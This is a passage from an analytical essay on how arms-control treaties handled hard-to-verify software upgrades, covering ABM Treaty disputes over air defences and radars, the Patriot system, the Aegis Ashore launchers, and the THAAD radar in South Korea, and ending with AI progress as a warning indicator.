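Software fits part of this model well, because an outsider usually can't see the investment. But an attack is unlikely to stop the upgrade, because code and data can survive in copies elsewhere, whereas bombing a factory can delay a weapon for years. An attack on a nuclear power could also cost far more than 20. Preventive war over a suspected software upgrade therefore seems unlikely between the United States, Russia and China. They are more likely to disperse their launchers, build more of them, or let local commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital.

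The pressure to fire first is greater on a state with only a few launchers. If its leaders believe during a crisis that an opponent can see all the launchers, they may want to fire before they lose them, even if the opponent's software works badly.

Mahnken sees some benefit in making rivals worry about the security of their nuclear forces, since they might then spend less on conventional ones. But the same worry could lead them to build larger nuclear forces and keep them on higher alert, which seems a poor trade for the United States.

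*Peaceful Uncertainty*, which combines a formal model with tests on past shifts in power, argues that a sudden "window of opportunity" is less dangerous than it appears, and that existing models predict too much war because they overlook how governments keep revising their uncertain estimates of each other's strength. This argument may apply only partly to software, since a rival would have little new information to revise its estimate with. But the owner's doubts about its software would also discourage a strike.

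### Can a state show that it has no upgrade?

A government that has not improved its software often wants its rival to know, particularly if the rival is adding weapons out of fear. A simple denial is unlikely to convince the rival. The Carter administration renounced any intention to hunt Soviet missile submarines, and official arms-control statements from 1980 to 1982 repeated the denial. Perse thought Moscow probably didn't believe it. Other American statements emphasised attacks on nuclear forces, and officials admitted that the Navy's submarine hunters couldn't reliably tell missile submarines from attack submarines. The statement for fiscal 1983 did not include the denial.

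Letting a rival inspect the software would also be risky. *Dual Use Deception* argues that proving compliance can expose other capabilities when a technology is closely integrated with the rest of a state's forces. Sonar software is integrated in this way because it also protects the Navy's own missile submarines. To prove that the software could not detect quiet submarines, the Navy would have to show how well it detects everything else, and a rival could use that information to avoid detection.

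Even a full demonstration would cover only the software version shown. The owner could keep a better one in a laboratory and install it later, so the rival would need continuing assurance, whether from negotiated inspections or from limits on visible equipment.

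## How did the ABM Treaty deal with air defences that could be upgraded?

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 was an early attempt to control hidden upgrades by limiting what a rival could see. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their whole territories against strategic ballistic missiles, the long-range missiles that carry most of their nuclear warheads. A nationwide defence would have pushed the other side to build more missiles. It might also have tempted its owner to strike first and shoot down the missiles fired in retaliation.

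The treaty allowed defences against aircraft, and the Soviet Union had thousands of anti-aircraft missiles. If better radars, data links or software let these missiles hit warheads, Moscow could gain a nationwide missile defence without adding a launcher. American officials called this problem "SAM upgrade", after surface-to-air missiles.

### From aircraft to warheads

Air defences and missile defences have the same main parts: a radar to find and track the target, a computer to predict its path, and a rocket to intercept it. But aircraft fly below about 30 kilometres, while a warhead from an intercontinental missile falls from space at about 7 kilometres a second and reflects far less radar energy than a bomber.

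Radar energy spreads out on the way to the target and again on the way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance. If a warhead reflects a thousandth as much energy as a bomber, the radar's detection range is about 5.6 times shorter (1,000^(1/4)). For example, a radar that detects a bomber at 300 kilometres would detect the warhead at about 53 kilometres, less than eight seconds before it arrived. If the system needs five seconds to react and its interceptor averages 2 kilometres a second, the interceptor would meet the warhead only about 4 kilometres from the radar.

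Now suppose new code raises the radar's signal-to-noise ratio tenfold. The detection distance grows by a factor of 10^(1/4), to about 95 kilometres, and the interceptor meets the warhead about 13 kilometres away. If data from a distant early-warning radar also lets the crew fire without the five-second delay, the meeting point moves out to about 21 kilometres. The launchers would look the same after both changes. Software can't make the rocket faster or more agile, however, and a real interception is much harder than in this simplified calculation.

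### The Tallinn dispute

For much of the 1960s, American analysts argued over a Soviet system they named after Tallinn, the Estonian capital. Its missile later became known in the West as the SA-5. A history published by the CIA traces the SAM-upgrade issue to a 1965 intelligence estimate and counts such missile disputes among analysts' main challenges well into the 1970s.

*Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence Helms to President Johnson* describes the split over the system's purpose. Richard Helms thought it was a defence against aircraft, as did the intelligence officers of the State Department, the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, and the head of the National Security Agency. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Army and the Air Force thought it was more likely a missile defence that could also shoot at fast, high-flying aircraft. Neither side was certain, so the estimate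 assessed the system in both roles.

The president could see this disagreement because an agency head who rejected the main text of an estimate could add a footnote to it, as Manteuffel explains in *An enigma behind the curtain*. Lieutenant General Joseph Carroll, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, used a footnote to object that his colleagues claimed more confidence than the evidence supported. The Army was then developing an American missile defence, so it stood to gain from a Soviet one, though that doesn't show that its analysts were wrong.

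Analysts eventually came to share Helms's view that the SA-5 was built for air defence, but this left open whether it could be converted to missile defence. A later *National Intelligence Estimate* in the State Department's historical records called such a conversion "unlikely", a judgement about likely Soviet decisions as much as about the equipment.

*Col. Wood's Papers on the ABM Study*, a top-secret American document from 1969, helps explain why the forecast mattered. It argued that the United States needed little further information about Soviet missile defences, because it had already built or planned enough weapons to overwhelm a far larger defence than analysts expected. One exception was a Tallinn system that could stop missiles. The paper treated a possible change to missiles already in place as a greater concern than the defence the Soviet Union was visibly building around Moscow,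 with 96 launchers planned.

### What Article VI restricted

According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, the treaty allowed each side two missile-defence sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow. The United States chose to defend a missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota, where its system was inactive from 1976.

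Negotiators could not also limit air defences, because Soviet officials resisted any such limit and the Americans wanted to keep the option of defending Europe against short-range missiles. Article VI therefore left the equipment legal but barred both sides from giving air-defence missiles, launchers or radars "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles" or testing them "in an ABM mode".

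The ban on capabilities was broader than the ban on testing, but outsiders could not check it directly. They could watch tests, because foreign radars and other sensors can follow a target missile over hundreds of kilometres. A commander is also unlikely to trust an interceptor that has never faced a realistic target. SALT II negotiators could later ask for observable differences between types of bomber, but an air-defence missile with new software can look the same as before.

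The treaty didn't define "tested in an ABM mode", so the United States published its own definition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000), it would count an interceptor test if any of the following applied:

- The target followed the path of a strategic ballistic missile.
- The test took place together with that of a missile-defence interceptor or radar at the same range.
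- The interceptor flew higher than it needed to for the aircraft it was supposed to shoot down.

Moscow never accepted this statement as binding. Research in laboratories stayed legal, because neither side could have verified a ban on it.

### Why radars received special limits

Missile defences of that period needed large radars to find warheads and guide interceptors to them. These radars took years to build, and satellites could see them. A country that began building many of them would reveal its plans long before the defence worked, however quickly it could produce interceptors or software.

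The treaty couldn't ban all such radars, because both countries needed some to warn of an attack, track satellites and monitor each other's tests. It therefore required new early-warning radars to be built at the edge of each country's territory and face outward. A radar there detects approaching warheads but covers little of the interior, where most interceptions would take place, and an attacker can destroy it early.

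The negotiators also limited phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once. Outside the permitted uses, a radar's average power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres could not exceed 3 million. An antenna 10 metres square transmitting 30 kilowatts on average would just reach the limit. This product largely determines how much sky a radar can search for small targets in a given time. Better software can't increase the product, so this rule came closer than any other in the treaty to a legal limit on collection. Outsiders can estimate the antenna's area from photographs and its power from the signal.

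### Disputes over radars

In 1973 and 1974, American intelligence observed an SA-5 radar operating during missile-defence tests at the Sary Shagan range in Soviet Kazakhstan. The radar could have been helping with range safety, which the American definition exempted. It could also have been recording how warheads look on radar as they re-enter the atmosphere, which would help engineers write better tracking software. The United States raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, a private US–Soviet forum the treaty had set up for such questions, and the activity soon stopped.

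The two governments agreed on a definition of "tested in an ABM mode" in 1978 and kept the text secret. According to the American government's public description, a radar that tracked a strategic missile counted as tested in an ABM mode only if a missile-defence radar was guiding an interceptor at the same time. The governments also agreed not to test air-defence and missile-defence equipment together at one range, and not to use air-defence radars as instruments to measure strategic missiles. This last rule limited the collection of data that a software upgrade would need, at least at the test ranges. They tightened the rules in 1985 after another dispute, over somewhat different Soviet radar operations.

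The United States never showed that the SA-5 had become a missile defence. In 1978 a government report judged that, to turn it into one, the Soviet Union would need to do much more testing, of a significantly different kind, and make visible changes to other parts of the system.

Some radars turned out to be quicker to install than the negotiators had assumed. In 1975 the Soviet Union moved a modular radar, which Americans called the Flat Twin, from Sary Shagan to the Kamchatka peninsula within months. A 1978 report estimated that building a single site around the new equipment would take about half a year, and that a nationwide defence would take years. The Soviet Union later abandoned the programme. If it had continued, radar construction would have given less warning.

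The most serious case was a large radar that American intelligence discovered in 1983 near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 740 kilometres from the nearest Soviet border. Moscow said it was for tracking satellites, which the treaty allowed anywhere. Washington replied that it looked like the other Soviet early-warning radars and covered a gap between them. A congressional delegation visited in 1987 and found an unfinished building with ordinary windows and no protection against a nuclear blast. In September 1989 the Soviet Union agreed to demolish the radar, and a month later its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly admitted that it violated the treaty.

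The rule had worked as intended, since the Americans found the radar years before it could operate. But the dispute took six years to resolve, and the radar was probably a cheap way to improve early warning rather than part of a missile defence. It would have operated at about 150 megahertz, less than a tenth of the frequency of modern missile-defence radars, so its tracking would have been less precise.

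### The SA-10 and SA-12

Two newer Soviet air-defence systems were harder to judge under the treaty because their designers had given them some ability to stop short-range missiles, which the treaty allowed. Soviet crews reportedly tested the larger version of the SA-12 against the SS-12, a missile with a range of roughly 900 kilometres. The Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations both said that the SA-12 might also have some ability to stop strategic missiles.

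The Bush administration's 1990 compliance report conceded that the evidence was insufficient to judge compliance. It also accepted that almost any air-defence missile has some slight chance of stopping a warhead, so only a "meaningful" capability would break the treaty, but nobody had agreed on what counted as meaningful. The SA-12 reportedly hit its target only once in 20 tests against short-range missiles, which suggests that it was a poor candidate for such a capability. Under this standard, a state could in principle improve such a system's software for years without its rival being able to tell when it had broken the treaty.

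By 1990 the treaty's American supporters were proposing ways to close the gap. One was to count any test against a target with a range above 500 kilometres, or a speed above about 2 kilometres a second, as a test in an ABM mode. This seemed practical because the United States and the Soviet Union had just agreed in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty to scrap their ground-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A second proposal would have capped the speed of air-defence interceptors at 2 to 3 kilometres a second. A third would have kept these interceptors away from early-warning radars, which could otherwise be used to direct them toward targets.

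The third proposal came closest to addressing the software problem, since it aimed at the link between two systems that were each legal. But distance limits a data link much less than it limits a radar, and a satellite can't detect whether two computers exchange data. The speed cap would have held up better against software upgrades, because an interceptor's speed depends on its rocket.

### The Patriot upgrade

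The United States upgraded its own air defences in this way. The Army designed the Patriot missile to shoot down aircraft and first tested it against a short-range ballistic missile in September 1986. The first upgrade for this role, PAC-1, mainly changed the software. It made the radar search at steeper angles, where a falling missile would appear, and changed how the computer chose and engaged targets. A second upgrade, PAC-2, added an interceptor with a new fuze and larger fragments. The launchers and radar still looked much the same from a distance.

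Patriot was first used in combat against missiles in 1991, when Iraq fired Scuds at Saudi Arabia and Israel. The Army first claimed success against about 80% of the missiles Patriot engaged in Saudi Arabia and 50% in Israel, then reduced these figures to 70% and 40%. In 1992, GAO found that the strongest kind of evidence that Patriot had destroyed the warhead existed for only about 9% of engagements. The true rate could have been higher, but the Army had collected too little data to know. Some critics, including the physicist Theodore Postol, thought it was close to zero.

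One failure came from the software. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, but stored one-tenth as a slightly inaccurate binary number, losing about 0.000000095 seconds with each count. After 100 hours without a restart, or 3.6 million counts, the error had grown to about a third of a second, in which time a Scud travels more than half a kilometre. Because of this error, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia searched the wrong part of the sky for an incoming Scud on 25 February 1991 and never fired. The missile killed 28 American soldiers the day before corrected software arrived.

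Patriot shows that code can give an air-defence system a new role and that the owner can send out an improvement within days, but also that the owner can greatly overrate the result. Patriot had passed its tests, but nobody had tested it running for 100 hours, and Iraq's modified Scuds often broke up on the way down, surrounding the warhead with debris. The Scuds were short-range missiles that arrived at well under half the speed of a strategic warhead. A Soviet observer would therefore have had little reason to fear that Patriot could stop intercontinental missiles, and could have learned most of this from the war.

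### The 1997 demarcation agreements

After the Gulf War, the United States began developing much better defences against theatre missiles, which have shorter ranges than strategic ones. Alexey Arbatov, the Russian arms-control scholar, pointed out in *The ABM Treaty and theatre ballistic missile defence* that no clear technical line separates the two kinds of missile. The physics supports him, because speed rises smoothly with range. For a missile on its most efficient path, ignoring the atmosphere,

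v ≈ 11.2 × √(s / (1 + s)) km/s, where s = sin(d / 12,742)

Here d is the range in kilometres, 12,742 is the Earth's diameter in kilometres, and the angle is in radians.

| Range | What it corresponds to | Approximate speed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 km | Lower end of the range band in the INF Treaty | 2.2 km/s |
| 900 km | The SS-12, a target in SA-12 tests | 2.9 km/s |
| 1,400 km | The SS-N-5, the shortest-range submarine missile that the 1972 agreements covered | 3.5 km/s |
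| 3,500 km | China's CSS-2 | 5.2 km/s |
| 5,500 km | Minimum range of a land-based strategic missile under the 1972 agreements | 6.1 km/s |
| 10,000 km | A typical intercontinental flight | 7.2 km/s |

If the SS-N-5, with a range of 1,400 kilometres, counted as strategic, a defence against the longer-range CSS-2 would break the treaty, which was a problem for Washington. In talks that began in 1993, according to the Congressional Research Service, the United States proposed that an interceptor should count as a strategic missile defence only if it had demonstrated that it could destroy a target travelling faster than 5 kilometres a second. Russia objected that an interceptor might be able to stop Russian missiles even if no test had shown it. It wanted the threshold set at 3 kilometres a second, a cap on the speed of interceptors, and limits on where and how many the United States could deploy.

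The two countries reached a compromise, which they signed with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine in September 1997:

- **Interceptors up to 3 km/s.** These complied automatically, provided that their owner never tested them against a target faster than 5 km/s or with a range above 3,500 kilometres.
- **Faster interceptors.** The same limits on targets applied, and neither side could base interceptors in space. Each government decided for itself whether the system otherwise complied with the treaty.

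The 3 km/s figure therefore divided systems into two categories but did not limit their speed. The Army's planned THAAD system, at about 2.8 km/s, fell into the simpler category, and the Navy's designs, at more than 4 km/s, fell into the other.

The negotiators chose test parameters because both sides could observe them. Radars can measure a target's speed and range, and the agreements required advance notice of tests. A government that kept its tests below the agreed limits to avoid detection would have no proof that its interceptors worked above them. That could deter it from relying on a hidden software upgrade, even if its rival never discovered it.

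But critics in the arms-control community argued that a defence that can stop a 5 km/s target doesn't suddenly fail at 7 km/s. If a radar detects both at 200 kilometres, for example, the slower warhead leaves 40 seconds to respond and the faster one about 29. Software that cut reaction time by ten seconds would nearly make up the difference. Decoys and other countermeasures would still be a problem for the defence, but the critics had a good case that a ban on tests left much of the capability in place.

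The agreements left several questions open. They required the parties to exchange details such as an interceptor's length, propellant and top demonstrated speed, and the frequency and power of its radar, but the items that the Congressional Research Service lists include nothing about software. Russia had wanted to ban satellites that track missiles and guide interceptors to them, but the United States refused. With data from such satellites, an interceptor could launch long before its own radar detected the warhead, so a permitted system could defend a much larger area without any change to its launchers.

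The agreements also promised only that theatre defences would not pose a "realistic threat" to the other side's strategic forces. Critics considered this weaker than Article VI, which they read as forbidding either side to give even one interceptor the ability to stop one strategic missile. The looser wording was more practical, since a few interceptors of doubtful ability can't stop a large retaliation. But it required each side to judge the other's whole force, including how many systems it would deploy and where, and Russia had failed to get limits on either.

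### After the treaty

President Clinton never sent the 1997 agreements to the Senate, where many Republicans opposed them, and they never came into force. The ABM Treaty itself still affected American plans. In July 2001, according to NTI, Pentagon reviewers warned that using missile-defence and other radars together in a test could violate it, and officials said they would postpone or change the test if necessary. President George W. Bush announced in December that the United States would withdraw, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002.

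Since then, the United States has been free to do openly what Article VI prohibited. In November 2020 a Navy destroyer used an SM-3 Block IIA, an interceptor designed mainly for theatre missiles, to destroy a target that imitated an intercontinental missile. The United States also upgraded the computers and software of its early-warning radars in California, Greenland and Britain so they could help guide missile defences. In 2000 the Clinton administration had asked Russia to amend the treaty to permit this role for the radars.

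It is hard to say how much credit the treaty deserves for the fact that neither country built a nationwide defence in the three decades before that, because such a defence would have been extremely expensive and fairly easy to defeat. In 1987 a Pentagon official testified that a small number of Minuteman missiles with decoys and chaff (clouds of radar-reflecting wire) could overcome the Moscow system. There is no public evidence that the Soviet Union ever tried to convert its air defences secretly, so the rules against doing so were never tested by a determined attempt to break them. The ratings below are judgements about how well those rules would have worked.

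| Hidden step towards a missile defence | Would the rules have exposed it? |
|---|---|
| Building large radars inland | Yes, years in advance |
| Fitting a faster interceptor | Probably, once the owner flew it |
| Recording warheads with an air-defence radar | Sometimes, if the radar was operating during a test |
| Linking air defences to early-warning radars | Only if the owner tested the link against a suitable target |
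| Writing better tracking code and testing it in simulation | No |

The last two rows have become more important as computing has improved. A modern simulator can test tracking code against thousands of imaginary warheads, though its owner would still need some real measurements, as with simulated radar images of vehicles. The rules worked best where an upgrade needed new hardware or a live test, and they assumed that a useful missile defence would need both. They also depended on a forum where either side could ask questions. Russia no longer has such a forum for American missile defences, even though the United States has since put SM-3 interceptors ashore in Romania and Poland. Moscow's main complaint about those sites concerns what else their launchers could fire.

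## Could Russia confirm what the Aegis Ashore launchers could fire?

The American interceptor sites in Romania and Poland use Aegis Ashore, a land version of the missile-defence system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers. The Romanian site, at Deveselu, opened on 12 May 2016. *Romania becomes part of the missile defence system* (Dąborowski and Rodkiewicz, 2016) described its purpose as stopping short- and medium-range missiles from the Middle East. Each site was to hold 24 SM-3 interceptors, according to the Atlantic Council's *Top Pentagon Official Disputes Russian Claims that Aegis Ashore Violates INF Treaty*.

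Aegis Ashore fires its interceptors from the Mk 41, a set of vertical launch tubes that can hold many kinds of missile. On ships, the Mk 41 also fires the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that strikes targets on land. The INF Treaty banned both ground-launched missiles of the Tomahawk's range and their launchers, but allowed Tomahawks at sea.

### What each side claimed

In 2014, according to the Arms Control Association, Moscow argued that a Mk 41 on land would break the INF Treaty's ban on possessing ground launchers for intermediate-range missiles. In June 2016, Vladimir Putin said that the Americans could swap interceptors for Tomahawks within hours. They would then only need to change the software, he said, and the Romanians would not notice. "How do we know what is inside them?" he asked about the launch tubes, according to MEMRI's *Two Weeks To NATO's Warsaw Summit* (2016).

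Washington replied that the Romanian and Polish launchers couldn't fire a Tomahawk. In June 2015 Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, said that Aegis Ashore "may look a lot like the system on a cruiser" but lacked the software, fire-control hardware and support equipment for attacking targets on land. He added that the United States had never tested it with a Tomahawk. The State Department repeated most of this in December 2017.

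The two governments' accounts had more in common than either admitted. Putin's claim that only the software needed changing implies that the installed software could not launch a Tomahawk. The governments disagreed about whether hardware was also missing, how long a conversion would take, and whether a launcher that could not yet fire a banned missile was already illegal.

### What the treaty said about launchers

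The INF Treaty (Reagan Library, 1987) defined a launcher for ground-launched cruise missiles as a fixed launcher or a mobile mechanism "for launching" one. It banned producing such launchers for missiles in the prohibited ranges. It exempted missiles, such as the SM-3, that a country had developed and tested solely to intercept objects above the ground.

Two further rules worked like the type rules in SALT II. If a country had tested a launcher with a ground-launched missile, all launchers of that type counted as tested. If a launcher had "contained or launched" a particular ground-launched missile, all launchers of that type counted as launchers for that missile. None of these provisions mentions software.

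The Federation of American Scientists' *Sunday's US Missile Launch, Explained* concludes that the Mk 41s were legal because none had fired a banned missile from the ground while the treaty was in force. That is slightly too simple, because containing a banned missile would also have made them illegal. The rules cover the consequences of a test but don't establish that an untested launcher is always legal. Moscow could still argue from the basic definition of a launcher that a Mk 41 is a mechanism for launching Tomahawks wherever it stands.

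Washington had the better legal case if its facts were right, but Russia could not check some of those facts. Russia might have detected a test launch, but probably not a Tomahawk in a launch tube or the equipment in a control room.

The INF Treaty also let Russia exploit a reversible difference in payload. The treaty defined a new ballistic missile's range as the greatest distance to which its owner had tested it. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *American Missiles and Russian Dachas*, Russia flew its RS-26 with a light payload far enough to escape the treaty's limits, then changed the payload, which shortened the range. The institute says Russia now uses this missile against Ukraine under the name Oreshnik.

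### How hard would a conversion be?

The most detailed technical case for Moscow's view came from Postol (2019), in *Russia may have violated the INF Treaty*. He argued that Aegis Ashore used the same mechanical and electronic components as Aegis ships. Each Mk 41 module holds eight canisters. The canisters for the SM-3 and the Tomahawk are both 22 feet (6.7 metres) long and connect to the launcher through the same 145-pin plug. Electronics in the canister identify the missile to the central computers.

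Postol compared the canister to a USB stick. He thought adding a Tomahawk would be about as simple as installing a driver, the small program a computer needs to read a new device.

This is good evidence that the tubes could physically accept a Tomahawk. It is weaker evidence that a site had everything else needed to fire one, because a crew also has to plan the missile's route and give it a target. Postol inferred from public design information that the equipment was the same as on a ship, while Washington said some of it was absent. Nobody outside the programme could tell who was right by looking at the launcher. Postol also conceded in his analogy that someone might have to load new software.

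Postol also calculated that the Aegis radar was too weak to help stop long-range Iranian missiles, so he thought Russian planners could reasonably wonder why the United States had built the sites. This argument is weaker if, as Dąborowski and Rodkiewicz wrote, the main targets were shorter-range missiles.

The military gain from a secret conversion would have been modest. Two sites with 24 tubes each could hold 48 Tomahawks. The four American destroyers that McKeon said were moving to Spain could carry up to 96 missiles each, or 384 in all. A ship would normally carry a mix of missile types, however. According to Postol, the United States had retired its nuclear Tomahawks between 2010 and 2013, though he thought it could build new ones quickly.

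Putin overstated the missile's speed as well. The Foreign Policy Research Institute reports that in 2019 he described the sites as suitable for Tomahawks that could reach Moscow in 10 to 12 minutes. Moscow is about 1,300 kilometres from the Polish site, so a missile would need to fly at 6,500 km/h or more to arrive that quickly. Tomahawks fly slower than sound and would take over an hour, but they are hard to detect, so Russia might still have had little warning.

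### The August 2019 test

The United States gave notice in February 2019 that it would leave the INF Treaty, blaming a banned Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. The treaty ended on 2 August. On 18 August the Pentagon fired a Tomahawk from a Mk 41 launcher on San Nicolas Island, California. The missile hit a target more than 500 kilometres away.

Willett reports in *US tests ground-launched missile concept previously banned under INF* that a Pentagon spokesperson said the "system tested" was not the same as Aegis Ashore, which was "not capable of firing a Tomahawk missile". The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the launcher was the same type as Aegis Ashore's. Both statements can be true, because a launcher is only one part of a system. But under the INF Treaty's type rules, the test would have let Russia argue that every Mk 41 on land was now a banned launcher.

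The Associated Press' *Putin says U.S. missile test warrants a response* (2019) quotes Putin as saying that firing from Romania or Poland "only requires software tweaks". He also argued that the Americans must have started work long before leaving the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists disagreed, since the test used an existing missile and an existing launcher that the Pentagon seemed to have simply bolted to a semi-trailer.

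The test showed that a Mk 41 on land can fire a Tomahawk if it has the right supporting equipment. It is weak evidence of how quickly a crew could convert Deveselu. American officials announced in March that they would hold the test in August, so they had at least five months to prepare, but they were assembling a new launcher and had no reason to hurry.

The US Army later developed the trailer idea into Typhon, a mobile launcher with four Mk 41 tubes in a shipping container, and has taken it to exercises in the Philippines and Australia. *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025) reports that Russia cited both deployments when it dropped its own moratorium on intermediate-range missiles in August 2025. Unlike with Aegis Ashore, Russia didn't need to confirm that the launcher could fire Tomahawks, because the Army had bought it for that purpose.

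### What an inspection could have shown

In October 2020 Putin proposed mutual inspections. Americans would check that Russia had not deployed the 9M729 missile in Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, and Russians would check that the Aegis Ashore launchers could not fire offensive missiles.

In early February 2022, the Spanish newspaper El País published a confidential American reply. Remarks by the Pentagon's spokesman appeared to confirm that the document was genuine, according to The Washington Times (2022). The United States said it would discuss a "transparency mechanism" to confirm the absence of Tomahawks at both sites, according to The Independent. In return, Russia would have to offer similar access to two of its missile bases, chosen by Washington. The United States would also have to consult its NATO allies, particularly Romania and Poland. According to *The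 U.S. and NATO Deliver Written Responses to Russia's Security Demands*, an analysis by the Polish institute PISM, the mechanism would most likely mean inspections.

The Kremlin's spokesman declined to comment. Later that month Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the United States withdrew from the talks where the two sides might have worked out the details.

Putin wanted proof that the launchers couldn't fire a Tomahawk, while Washington offered proof that no Tomahawks were there. Inspectors could have confirmed the absence of Tomahawks fairly easily, since each site had only 24 canisters. Postol notes that nobody can tell an SM-3 canister from a Tomahawk canister by its appearance, so inspectors would have needed to look inside.

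Proving that the launchers couldn't fire a Tomahawk would have been harder. If Washington was right that the sites lacked the necessary fire-control hardware, inspectors could have seen that certain cabinets or consoles were missing. But to know which equipment a Tomahawk launch required, they would probably have needed to see it on an American destroyer, which the Navy would have had good reason to refuse.

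Even a complete inspection could not have shown how quickly the United States could bring in the missing code and equipment. Suppose Russian inspectors make one surprise visit a month, at a random time. If a conversion takes two weeks, a visit has about a 47% chance of catching it in progress. If it takes eight hours, the chance is about 1%. Inspections could therefore have been quite useful if Washington was right about the hardware, but nearly useless if conversion took only hours, as Putin claimed.

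Experts told VOA that the world would notice if the United States converted Aegis Ashore into an offensive system. A large delivery of missiles would be hard to hide from the host country, though canisters of Tomahawks would look like a routine delivery of interceptors.

The Federation of American Scientists also doubted that any amount of openness would have satisfied Putin, because he seemed to object mainly to missile defences in Europe. If so, inspections might have reassured European governments more than Moscow.

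### One radar with two modes

China had a similar dispute with the United States over a radar in South Korea. In 2017 the US Army installed a THAAD battery at Seongju to shoot down North Korean missiles. Its radar, the AN/TPY-2, has two modes. In terminal mode it guides the battery's own interceptors. In forward-based mode it tracks missiles soon after launch and sends the data to other defences, including those that protect the United States.

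The THAAD radar has a terminal mode and a forward-based mode. A US Army manual states that "the hardware used by the two modes is identical", while the software, operating logic and communications differ. *THAAD Radar Ranges* (2016), a post by the analyst George Lewis on the blog Mostly Missile Defense, quotes the manual and reports that a crew can switch modes in eight hours or less. South Korean newspapers gave ranges of 600 kilometres for terminal mode and 1,800 to 2,000 kilometres for forward-based mode.

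Software can change the range this much because it controls how long the radar's beam stays on a target. A beam that stays ten times as long collects ten times as much energy, which extends the radar's reach about 1.8 times by the fourth-root rule for radar range. Lewis starts from an earlier estimate he made with Postol, in which the beam stays on a warhead for a tenth of a second. The other rows apply the fourth-root rule, each adding one change to the row above.

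| Assumption | Approximate range |
|---|---|
| Warhead, 0.1 seconds per look, signal 20 times the noise | 870 km |
| One second per look | 1,550 km |
| Signal only 12.4 times the noise | 1,740 km |
| Missile still under power, reflecting ten times as much as a warhead | 3,100 km |

The second and third rows need no new hardware. If the radar looks longer at each target, it can follow only a tenth as many targets, or check each one a tenth as often. That would work poorly for a battery facing dozens of North Korean missiles, but well for watching a few long-range launches.

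The radar would also have met the ABM Treaty's hardware limit for phased-array radars, had the treaty still applied. Lewis estimates its average power at 81 kilowatts and its antenna area at 9.2 square metres. Multiplying the two gives about 0.75 million watt-square-metres, a quarter of the limit.

China objected that the radar could look deep into its territory and track its intercontinental missiles, which could help American defences stop any that survived a first strike. U.S. Forces Korea replied in its *THAAD Fact Sheet* (2017) that the radar was strictly for defending South Korea against short- and medium-range North Korean missiles. It acknowledged that the radar was physically the same as two in Japan that help defend the American homeland, but said that the software and missions were different.

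Lewis found both positions plausible. The radar's range in terminal mode is limited, but the equipment can detect objects much farther away and nothing prevents a quick switch of modes. He thought China could surely tell which mode was in use, presumably because a radar has to transmit and its signals would differ between modes. He also believed American officials who said they did not plan to switch, but noted that intentions can change.

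### What the two disputes share

In both cases, the owner described a real difference between two systems, but the rival could see that most or all of the hardware was the same. The table compares the two cases.

| | Aegis Ashore launchers | Radar in South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner said was different | Software, fire-control hardware, support equipment | Software and mission |
| What the rival could observe | The launchers, but not the contents of the tubes | The radar, and probably its mode |
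| Time to reverse the difference | Hours, according to Putin; Washington gave no estimate | Eight hours or less |
| What the owner would give up | A tube for an interceptor with each Tomahawk | The ability to guide the battery's interceptors |

The radar was easier to monitor and also easier to convert. Seeing its current mode helped China only a little, because eight hours' notice of a switch would leave no time to build anything in response, though China could still move its launchers or raise their alert level.

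The last row offers some reassurance, because both conversions had drawbacks. Bizhankook, a South Korean news site, says that the battery cannot operate its interceptors while the radar is in forward-based mode. Switching would therefore leave South Korea less protected, and the United States already had similar radars in Japan. A rival can weigh these drawbacks without inspecting anything, but it can't be sure that the owner would still care about them in a major crisis.

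Otherwise, China and Russia had to rely on promises. South Korea's president Moon Jae-in adopted a policy called the "three nos", which included staying out of the American missile-defence system. His successor, Yoon Suk Yeol, elected in 2022, said the policy had been only Moon's political position and not a commitment to China, according to The EurAsian Times.

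## Can compute or AI progress serve as a warning sign?

In the disputes over Aegis Ashore and the radar in South Korea, Moscow and Beijing could point to a particular machine. A program that searches sonar recordings or satellite images for nuclear weapons runs in an ordinary computer room, so a rival has nothing similar to point to. Outsiders can still follow four parts of the wider effort that would produce such a program, even without the owner's help.

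| What outsiders can watch | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure: chips, data centres, power | Capacity to train and run models | Who uses the computers, and for what |
| Performance of publicly available models | The least that the country's best developers can do | Unreleased models and all military ones |
| Military AI spending and contracts | Problems the armed forces are paying to solve | Secret contracts, and whether the product works |
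| Research papers | Methods that the country's scientists know | Whether anyone has put a method into service |

A warning indicator is an observation that is more likely if a rival is building a capability than if it isn't. All four can qualify, but AI is also a large civilian industry, so each of them also changes for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons.

### How much a sign proves

Bayes' rule shows how far a new observation should move an analyst's opinion. Let p be the starting probability that a rival has a disarming programme. Let a be the chance of seeing the sign if the programme exists, and b the chance of seeing it if it doesn't. After seeing the sign, the probability is

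p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose, for illustration, that the analyst starts with a 5% estimate that a rival has a programme, and that a surge in the rival's computing power would appear 90% of the time with a programme and 70% of the time without one. Among 1,000 such rivals, 50 would have a programme, and 45 of those would show a surge. Of the 950 without a programme, 665 would also show a surge. Only 45 of the 710 rivals with a surge, or about 6%, would have a programme, so the surge barely changes the analyst's estimate.

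If another sign appeared 50% of the time with a programme and 5% of the time without, it would appear in 25 of the 50 rivals with a programme and in about 48 of the rest. Seeing it would therefore raise the probability of a programme to about 34%. Half of all programmes would never show this sign, but it is still much stronger evidence than the surge because it is ten times as likely with a programme as without one, whereas the surge is only 1.3 times as likely.

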